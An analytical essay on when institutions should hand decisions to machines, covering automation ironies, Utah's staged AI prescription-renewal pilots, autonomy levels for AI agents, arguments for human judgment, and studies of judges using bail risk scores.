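In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of its human operators. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. Operators need the most skill at that moment, but their skills may have slowly faded from lack of practice. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's warning that a "formerly experienced operator" who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one."

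People often recognise a machine's mistake because they know roughly what the answer should have been, and they keep that knowledge by doing the work themselves. To supervise an AI tool, a radiologist needs experience both of using it and of reading images unaided, but gaining one may mean losing some of the other. Researchers have reported a loss of unaided skill among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

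### Too little trust or too much

Aversion leads people to use a machine too little, while inattention and drift lead them to use it too much. Lost practice makes it harder for them to tell which mistake they are making. Sceptics who predict both under-reliance and over-reliance can explain any record after the fact, so they have to say when to expect each.

Whether people become averse to a machine or stop checking it probably depends on whether they see its errors. A false alarm is usually obvious to whoever responds to it, and people scrutinize new tools closely, so aversion should dominate in both cases. Where errors are rare, or nobody learns of them, nothing provokes aversion and people have less and less reason to check. A nurse might therefore dismiss a monitor's alarms and also take its silence as proof that the patient is fine.

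One way to test the sceptics' view is to compare two machines with the same error rate, one that mostly raises false alarms and one that mostly misses real cases. If the sceptics are right, staff will come to trust the second machine more, even where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. If experience teaches people what they need to know, they will trust it less in those cases.

### The reply from the field

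Researchers who study experts at work have long complained that laboratory tasks leave out what experts know, and the complaint is fair here. Participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion saw the same data as the model, so none of them could have known a fact the model lacked, such as a broken leg. The recruiters judged applications assembled from survey answers and were told to consider only mathematics. If experienced users have an advantage, it comes largely from knowing things missing from the machine's data, and both designs removed most of that advantage.

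*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that safety specialists treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. The surgical nurses' habit of checking how a patient was lying is a small example.

Meehl's studies are harder to dismiss in this way, because his clinicians usually had more information than the formula and still predicted less accurately. Kahneman and Klein think this happened because the available cues were weak, and people are bad at finding weak cues and using them consistently. They point out that research in Meehl's tradition has produced no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. People generally find strong, simple cues when feedback is quick.

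On this account, a radiologist who discounts a tool's high score because she can see a surgical scar is probably right. There is much less reason to trust a colleague who overrules the tool because something about the image bothers him, no matter how long he has used it.

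## The case for written and measured thresholds

A hospital can count how often a diagnostic tool is wrong, how often a radiologist is wrong without it, and how often her overrides help patients. Supporters of written thresholds want institutions to collect these numbers, and to state what a machine must achieve, before they let it decide. The machine would then gain authority in stages, with people checking less of its work as its record grows.

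The best argument for written and measured thresholds is that an institution sees far more of a tool's errors than any one member of its staff. A clinician who learns of five errors a year can't conclude much from them, but a hospital with 100 such clinicians can study 500 a year if someone collects them. Setting a limit in advance also makes bad results harder to excuse. The space shuttle's engineers still excused some, so someone outside the daily work needs to enforce the limit.

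### The parts of a scheme

A scheme of this kind starts with a human baseline, the error rate of the people who now make the decision. With the costs in the earlier example, the machine's error limit rises from 3% to 5.5% if people err in 10% of cases instead of 5%. An institution that has never measured its staff's error rate can't say which limit is right.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the machine runs on real cases and the institution records its answers without showing them to anyone. Staff decide as usual, so the machine can't harm anyone or influence the people it is being compared with. The institution then compares the machine's answers with the staff's decisions and, where it can, with what happened to the patients. The machine passes if its errors stay under a stated limit. Along with that limit, the institution has to specify how many cases the trial needs and what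 counts as an error, ideally with separate figures for misses and false alarms.

After release, people check a sample of the machine's decisions and follow a further rule for when to withdraw its authority. This rule is hard to set. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor checks 100 of them at random. The AI normally errs in 0.5% of cases, but after some change it errs in 2%. If the hospital suspends it whenever the sample contains an error, it will suspend the normal system in about 40% of months. If the hospital waits for three errors in one month's sample, it will wrongly suspend the normal system in only about 1% of months, but it will catch the worse system in only about a third of months. On average, the worse system would run for three months and issue about 60 faulty prescriptions before the hospital suspended it.

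### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried staged authority in public. A 2024 law lets a state office waive rules for a company during a trial period, and since January 2026 Doctronic has used such a waiver to let its AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew about 190 listed medicines, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban, for up to 90 days at a time. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

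The state has since approved two narrower pilots. One lets an AI from the company Legion renew some psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce has summarised its terms. The other lets Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) includes the company's description of that pilot's stages.

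| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
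| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval before each new stage. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the rule of three puts the rate of such harm below about 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, the limit is about 0.6%. Both figures make the AI look safer than the evidence shows, because two doctors approved everything the first 100 patients received. Only the other 400 test the AI's unaided prescribing, so the limit for that is 0.75%.

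A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 4% chance of appearing among those 400. The pilot could also miss harms that develop slowly, since its first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks. Nolla's choice of acne, which it calls low risk, protects against rare disasters better than the number of patients does.

The 95% target is looser than it sounds, because five disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Legion's limits are tighter, but even nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, the most they allow, are compatible with a rate of about 1.6%.

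### What counts as agreement

Doctronic's early results depend on how agreement between the AI and doctors is counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

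Doctronic quotes the 97% figure in public. But the second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had not accepted the AI's recommendation, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 91% of cases in which the first doctor accepted the recommendation, they would probably have questioned some of those. Doctors also thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious. If that share held for all its refusals, they agreed with about 85% of its decisions overall. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% target only on the 97% figure, and would miss Legion's 98% target on all three figures.

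The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The company's doctors also judged each case after the AI had decided it, using the information it had gathered, so this was not a silent trial. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might have seen nothing wrong. The American College of Physicians similarly objected in a letter to the state's medical board that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

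The state can fairly answer that many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to patients' health records, and compared the information available to the AI with the information American clinicians routinely use to decide renewals. This is the right kind of comparison, but to complete it the state would need to know how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and none of the benchmarks in the Doctronic agreement measures that.

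Accounts of the pilot even differ over what the 250 refers to. In the agreement, it is the first 250 patients. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes it as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. The state may have tightened the terms, since the agreement lets it amend the plan in writing. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines average little more than one for each, so a fault that affected only apixaban could easily go unnoticed.

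### Who can stop it

Either the state or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The state can therefore withdraw the AI's authority whenever it likes, but there is no stated point at which it must. Doctronic has to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who feels ill on a renewed medicine may well tell their own doctor rather than the company.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and that the AI had to show "consistent safety" before it could advance. The doctor's review addresses the first stage, but the board was also worried about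 later stages, and the letter gave no figure for consistent safety.

The stages have at least slowed things down. Doctronic was still in the first one about seven months after it began. According to a spring status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit either. Nonalgorithmic cites company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Whatever stopped the others, a clean record on the completed requests is evidence only about the kind of request the AI completes.

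### Autonomy as a design choice

Utah's list of permitted medicines limits what the AI may do, and review by a doctor limits how far it may act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats these as separate controls for AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as giving answers. It calls what an agent may do its agency and how far it may act alone its autonomy.

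"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it rise with the agent's abilities. Its five levels describe the user's role, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In one example, an agent with the same tools and abilities at every level helps someone research a topic. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A consultant can comment on the agent's plan or pause the agent, but may have no way to take control directly. An outside body could certify the level at which an agent operates, so that other developers would know what to expect of it.

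In these terms, Utah's doctors start as approvers and end as something close to observers. A certificate would record only the role the designer intended, but a hurried approver may be an observer in practice. Choosing a level also doesn't settle how much evidence should justify moving to the next one.

### Updating authority case by case

Fixed stages respond slowly, because a machine that does badly just after passing a test keeps its new authority until someone steps in. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting authority continually as evidence arrives. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation, u_AI, with one from a method it has already validated, u_ref:

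u = α × u_AI + (1 − α) × u_ref

The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it delegates fully. If the AI would put 10% of a fund into a company's shares and the older method would put in 6%, an α of 0.25 means the fund invests 7%. The organisation sets α from the AI's record, the consequences of a mistake, and its current beliefs about conditions it can't observe directly. It notes the AI's stated confidence but does not treat it as a reason for trust.

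In Dixon's simulations this policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the older method did best. The comparison favours Dixon's policy somewhat, because he scored every policy on the objective that his was designed to optimise.

Nobody can renew a quarter of a prescription, so a yes-or-no decision needs a cut-off instead. A simple Bayesian version starts with a guess, for instance by treating the AI as if it had already made one error in 20 cases. After n real cases with k errors, its estimated error rate is (1 + k) / (20 + n), and the institution delegates when

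(1 + k) / (20 + n) < e*

where e* is the break-even error rate. If e* is 3%, the AI qualifies after only 14 cases without an error. An institution that wants to be 95% sure the true rate is below 3% would need 80, which is much closer to the rule of three's 100. The formula can't say which standard to use, and the opening guess matters a good deal when there are few cases.

A long record causes the opposite problem. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 cases perfectly and then starts to err in one case in ten. The estimated error rate will not pass 3% until the AI has handled about 4,300 more cases and made about 430 errors. A usable rule has to give old cases less weight or allow for changing conditions.

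### Numbers and distrust

Institutions may also adopt numbers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." He argued that officials and experts turn to strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust them, while those with secure standing prefer judgment. Victorian actuaries told Parliament that sound insurance depended on their discretion, which no fixed formula could replace. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis stricter and more uniform as railways, utilities and rival agencies attacked its projects.

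Utah may have added pass marks to its later pilots to answer critics. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five AI specialists overseeing the Doctronic pilot include no doctors, though the state says several medical professionals reviewed it before launch. A regulator in that position has good reason to want a figure it can show to critics. Doctronic's agreement set no pass marks, while the later pilots have them. But the state may simply have learned to write better agreements.

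Defenders of measurement can accept this history. A threshold adopted under pressure may still be good, and outsiders are sometimes right to distrust experts, as Meehl's studies of clinicians suggest. An unwritten threshold is also a choice, and outsiders can hardly check it.

Porter's argument is a stronger objection to the choice of what to measure. An institution under attack will prefer a number it can produce quickly and defend easily, and agreement with doctors is such a number. That number would be useful if pilots with low agreement went on to harm more patients than pilots with high agreement. Nobody can yet make that comparison in Utah, where the state has left most outcome measures to the later stages.

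## The case that accuracy alone should not decide

Suppose Utah collected the outcome data it lacks and found that the AI renews prescriptions more safely than doctors do. Supporters of measured thresholds would let the AI decide, as would many other people. Far fewer would let an equally accurate machine send people to prison. If those who refuse are right, performance is the wrong test for some decisions, whether a nurse judges it from experience or a hospital measures it.

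Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that what computers can do doesn't settle what they ought to do. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and it alarmed him that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. He also objected when the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum concluded that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise.

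That conclusion still rests on something computers lack, so it would not hold for a wise enough machine. Three other arguments depend less on the machine's limits. The first is that evaluating something is a different kind of task from describing it. The second is that institutions owe reasons to the people they judge, and that a person must give those reasons. The third is that someone must be accountable for the result.

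### Describing and evaluating

A prediction that an infant has an infection describes the infant, so a blood test can prove it wrong. Deciding whether the infant is sick enough to justify a risky treatment is an evaluation, which no test can prove right. Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn't do*, argues that people should not delegate evaluations to machines at all. Robbins's reasons are that nobody can say how well a machine evaluates, that machines lack the moral agency evaluation requires, and that they might change our values. We also judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and Robbins holds that current AI cannot provide them.

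In practice, description and evaluation are hard to separate. An employer who wants a machine to find good employees has to choose a measurable stand-in for "good", such as sales. In *Humans in the Loop*, an article on how the law uses people to supervise algorithms, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that such stand-ins can carry value judgments. The machine predicts only sales, but the employer treats its prediction as a judgment of whether the applicant would be a good employee.

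Measured thresholds contain value judgments too. A hospital that counts a missed infection as ten times as bad as needless treatment has made a value judgment before it measures anything. Robbins is right that accuracy figures can't settle everything, but this shows only that people must choose the values. They could choose them once, in advance, and let the machine handle each case.

People's performance can be hard to measure too, since there is no independent right answer to check a judge's sentencing against. We assess judges partly by the reasons they give. Language models can now also write plausible reasons, so the question is whether a judge's reasons offer something that a machine's do not.

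### Reasons from a person

A person sentenced to prison needs to know why, if only to decide whether to appeal. Reasons can also make a decision easier to accept. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

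In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that the demand for explanation gives no reason to prefer human judges. According to Cox, people want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the ones that produced it. A machine can't give one if nobody can follow its workings, or if those workings make no sense as a justification. Cox claims that a conscientious judge often can't give one either.

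In Cox's example, a bystander named Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowded junction. She hacks it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, who sues her. The judge thinks two legal theories are equally likely to be correct. Under one, the cyclist wins because public necessity doesn't excuse using a person as a mere means, while under the other, public necessity is a complete defence and Turner wins. Under each theory, the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.

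| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| For the cyclist | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, admitting to a coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The first two rulings are equally good bets, so the judge can rationally toss a coin. If Turner wins the toss, the judge still has to write an opinion. The case has a clear answer under both theories, so an opinion that admitted to the toss would be wrong whichever theory is correct. He therefore explains that public necessity is a complete defence and doesn't mention the toss.

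Few real cases are so evenly balanced, but Cox argues that the problem persists when a judge leans toward one theory and weighs how bad each mistake would be. Explaining that calculation would usually defeat its purpose as well. In an easy case, every theory the judge takes seriously leads to the same answer, so readers can't tell from the opinion which one the judge would follow in a harder case.

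Cox has a good argument against anyone who values judicial opinions as accurate reports of how judges decide. But opinions have other uses. The cyclist doesn't need to know about the coin to appeal on the ground that public necessity is not a complete defence. If the same court later refuses that defence to someone else, it will have to explain the difference. Cox's judge is also conscientious, while requiring explanations to match a judge's real reasons matters most when the judge is hiding a bad one, such as prejudice. Cox grants that the judge's character may matter more if opinions can't reveal how judges decide, but treats that as a separate argument.

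A court could adopt a machine's written reasons and defend them in the same way. The losing side needs someone who must defend the reasons and can change the decision if they fail. Much of the case for reasons from a person is therefore a case for making someone answerable for the decision.

The demand for reasons is also a problem for defenders of tacit judgment. The radiologist who ordered extra scans on a hunch explained his decision no better than an opaque machine does. His hunches may have been right, but people who want humans in charge because humans give reasons can't use that argument to defend his hunches.

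### What counts as a better decision

Cox is equally critical of the other side. The law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that concerns about bias, dignity and similar values support a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but not a general right to a human one. He says people have already put their judgments into the machine, so the question is when they should decide. Cox replies that Huq assumes we know what makes a decision better.

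Suppose we are 90% confident in a legal theory that favours the defendant. If it is right, ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, with a loss of 1. We give a 10% chance to a rival theory under which ruling for the defendant is a disaster, with a loss of 50. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from ruling for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 50 = 5 from ruling for the defendant. A careful judge would therefore rule for the plaintiff, but a machine that followed only the more likely theory would rule for the defendant.

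These figures assume that both theories measure harm on the same scale. Cox says they often don't, and that nobody has solved this problem. The objection also applies only to machines that follow a single fixed theory, and a human judge can follow a favourite theory just as rigidly. Cox describes research on machines that are uncertain about people's goals and ask before they act.

Cox prefers to ask how many cases one choice should settle. Delegating to a machine usually settles many at once. This suits driving, where there is no time to deliberate and even human drivers rely on fixed rules, such as not swerving for squirrels. But courts exist partly to decide hard cases, and each new one may raise a consideration that nobody had thought of. That is a reason to have people decide hard cases, even if they explain themselves no better than machines.

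### Meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch argues that people can hardly enforce their rights if nobody can be held accountable. It opposes fully autonomous weapons, which would select and fire on targets without "meaningful human control". The phrase has since spread beyond weapons. In *Human Control Over Autonomous Robots*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use weapons and surgical robots as examples to argue that judges who use AI need such control too.

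The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Each outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A doctor who signs a hundred prescription renewals without reading them provides very little control. Robbins objects that attempts to secure control skip the first step, which is for institutions to decide which outputs a machine may produce at all.

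Answerability doesn't obviously require a person to make every decision. A hospital could take responsibility for its machine, compensate patients the machine harms and switch it off when necessary. Defenders of human decisions can reply that compensation comes too late for someone in prison, who needs to reach a person with the power to reconsider the case. But that person could hear appeals while a machine makes the original decision.

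### The person in the loop

Institutions often try to make a machine answerable by having a person review or approve its output. Crootof and colleagues report that more than forty American government policies require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions. They warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. A person and a machine together may combine their faults instead of the strengths that such lists suggest. A slow or biased person may hold up a fast machine, or an inflexible machine may leave the person no room for judgment.

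Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its unreviewed accusations were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a person had reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so we can't credit the reviewers with the whole improvement.

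Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in the loop, and only some of them concern accuracy. The person may catch errors or take over in an emergency, but may also give reasons, protect people's dignity, take responsibility, slow the process down or preserve a job. One person can fill several roles at once, but a reviewer with thirty seconds per case may slow a system down without catching its mistakes. An institution therefore has to decide what its reviewer is for before it can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding.

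### Moral crumple zones

A reviewer with little control over a decision may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the instruments showed the valve as closed, and no gauge showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,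 but she objects that they took the blame while the control room's designers, and managers who had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began, largely escaped it.

*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, reports that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, whereas in Elish's account the blame fell on operators. Both findings could be true. Elish's operators had formal control when things went wrong, which made them obvious people to blame. Without such a person, people may blame whoever chose the machine. An institution that adds a reviewer to provide accountability for a machine's decisions could then shield its own managers from blame instead.

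Crootof and colleagues suggest a fairer standard, under which it may be legitimate to hold someone responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. British clinicians who assume they will be held responsible for an automated heart reading could meet this standard on a quiet shift but not on a busy one.

### A refusal worth defending

People who reject a more accurate machine often doubt that it is more accurate. A parole board that rejects a risk score because it ignores a prisoner's illness is making the experienced user's argument that the machine misses relevant facts. If the board objects that the score predicts arrests instead of crimes, it is asking for better measurement. Suppose instead that everyone accepts the measure, and that the machine makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases while the board makes 60. Any remaining disagreement is about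 something other than accuracy. Supporters of measured thresholds would let the machine decide. Anyone who still prefers the board accepts 20 extra mistakes, which may include prisoners held needlessly and released prisoners who go on to hurt someone.

Anyone who would keep a parole board that makes more mistakes than a machine has to name something else valuable that its members do. They might listen to the prisoner, defend their decision to him, or show mercy for a reason that nobody had listed in advance. These would matter even if the machine never made a mistake, but the prisoner gets none of them from a board that signs whatever the machine recommends. He might reasonably accept some risk to himself in return for a real hearing. It is harder to justify the risk to future victims, who have no say. If the decision is whether to renew a prescription for blood pressure pills, and the measure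 of accuracy already counts everything a doctor might have noticed, it is hard to think of anything the doctor's approval adds that would be worth 20 extra mistakes.

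## Judges: do those who decide find out when they were wrong?

The parole board in that example could compare its 60 mistakes with the machine's 40. A judge who decides on bail can't make that comparison, because she never learns about one kind of mistake. At an American bail hearing, which often lasts only a few minutes, the judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial and on what conditions. She mainly has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble. In many courts she also sees a risk score, which a formula calculates from facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record.

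Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants and recommends releasing 700. The judge detains the other 300, as the tool advises, but she also detains 100 of the 700. Of the 600 she releases, 60 miss a court date or are arrested again. She can count those 60 mistaken releases, but not her mistaken detentions, because nobody sees what the 100 people she held against the tool's advice would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way.

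If those 100 defendants were no riskier than the ones she released, 10 would have misbehaved and she detained the other 90 unnecessarily. If she is good at spotting risky defendants, perhaps 60 would have misbehaved and she detained only 40 unnecessarily. Her records look the same in both cases, so she can't find out whether her overrides were good decisions.

The judge hears only about mistaken releases, so she learns only to release fewer people like those. If she had detained another 100 of the 600 people she released, picked at random, she would have seen about 50 mistakes instead of 60 and might have thought her judgment was improving. Kahneman and Klein's condition of clear feedback fails here in a particularly bad way, because all the feedback she gets favours detention. Crowded jails and defence lawyers put pressure on her to release more people, but she still doesn't learn which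 detentions were mistaken.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky ran an early large-scale test with a law that took effect in June 2011. It required judges to consider a risk score and recommended against money bail, a sum the defendant must pay to get out of jail, unless the score was high. The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail a good deal, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

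Judges would return to their old habits if experience taught them only to be more cautious. Those who followed the law released more people and so saw more failures, but they couldn't see the needless detentions they had avoided. Judges may also have gone back because the novelty wore off, or because they had noticed something wrong with the scores. We can't tell from their return whether the old habits were better.

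In Virginia, judges received a risk score when sentencing people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Here too, judges appeared to use the scores less over time. They were also lenient with young defendants, whom the formula rated as high risk. The formula estimated only the risk of reoffending, which is higher for young people, while many judges also think youth makes a person less to blame, so this leniency is not evidence that judges predicted reoffending poorly.

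The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). He found that they used risk scores to get through routine cases quickly or to justify decisions, but set a score aside when they thought it missed something serious. Some of those exceptions may have been wise, but a judge who cites the score only when it agrees with her will learn very little about how good it is.

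### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky's law makes it possible to separate the effect of a risk score, which predicts what a defendant will do, from the effect of a recommendation about how the judge should respond. Before the law took effect in June 2011, judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added advice not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to measure the effect of the advice alone.

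Albright compared the change in decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in the first two groups. That figure overstates the recommendation's effect because the law also made judges consider a score that some had been ignoring. To correct for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, so any jump in decisions must come from the risk level itself. Comparing the jumps before and after the law suggested that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

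A second check covered people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without the score that they were low risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge expects for a mistake. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15% chance of misbehaving if released. She expects 10 units of blame if she releases him and he misbehaves, and she would accept up to 1 unit to avoid setting bail. Releasing him carries an expected blame of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so she sets bail. If an official recommendation to release him would halve the blame, the expected blame falls to 0.75 and she lets him go. Her prediction hasn't changed, but the highest risk she will accept has doubled, from 10% to 20%.

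The study doesn't measure blame directly, and judges may instead have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted, or accepted it to save time. Under any of these explanations, they relied more on the machine without learning anything about its accuracy. An unwritten threshold for relying on a machine can shift a lot when an institution changes who is held responsible for a bad result.

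Judges can also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who studied arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were too high or too low by accident still affected the sentences.

So a recommendation can offset the caution judges learn from visible failures. Whether it should do so depends on where someone has set the cutoff between "release" and "detain", and the same predictions are compatible with many cutoffs. Kentucky's judges became more lenient because the state had recommended leniency for most defendants. A stricter cutoff might just as easily have made them harsher.

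### Nine judges in ten

To find out whether judges are right to override a risk score, researchers have to estimate what the people the judges detained would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the US to give bail judges a risk score. Judges there often overrode the score for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

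Their method relies on defendants having been assigned to judges largely by chance, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar people. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the researchers find the score below which 70% of defendants fall. The tool would release these people if it were exactly as lenient as she is. No judge released that whole group, but some came close. Suppose that 12% of the people released misbehaved when judges released 80% of the group, and 13% did when judges released 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the tool. If 16% of the people the first judge released misbehaved, she chose worse than the tool would have.

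Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate separates poor prediction from strictness. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskier, but wants to detain more people, scores the same as the tool on this measure. The weak point is extending the line to people whom few judges released. Angelova and colleagues extended it in several ways, including one that gave only upper and lower limits, and got similar results.

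On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, while 10% beat it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The two groups had been judges for about the same length of time, which is the most telling result for the dispute about experience. If years of practice taught people when to overrule a score, the better group should have served longer. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could not have identified them by counting overrides, because both groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on paper.

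Not all of this evidence supports the sceptics, however. Angelova and colleagues built a formula that predicted the judges' own decisions from the same facts the tool had, much as Lewis Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the formula, as Goldberg's clinicians almost always had, but the better ones clearly outperformed it, so they must have been using something that wasn't in the data.

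The better judges could put part of what they knew into words. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race. A court could list the first three factors for new judges, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford before setting bail. Nobody has yet shown that a new judge with such a list would match the better judges, so we don't know whether a rule could capture all they know.

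The weaker judges also behaved as we would expect from selective labels. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained many more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The misconduct rate among those they released did not detectably improve, after adjusting for how many they released.

### A trial in which the judge did better

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Researchers randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, along with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a written promise to return. The same judge decided cases with and without this information.

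Randomisation gets around part of the selective labels problem. The share of defendants who would behave well if released should be about the same with and without the score. Every one of these people either goes free or faces bail needlessly, so if one number rises by some amount, the other must fall by the same amount:

change in needless bail = −(change in well-behaved releases)

If 600 of every 1,000 defendants are released without bail and behave when the judge has no score, and 620 do when she has one, the score has spared about 20 people needless bail. We can calculate this without knowing how many others still faced needless bail.

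In the trial, the score made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate, though it did influence decisions a little. The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its advice and about 76% after seeing it. The share of defendants facing cash bail hardly changed, from 25% to 26%, so the score mostly affected which defendants faced it.

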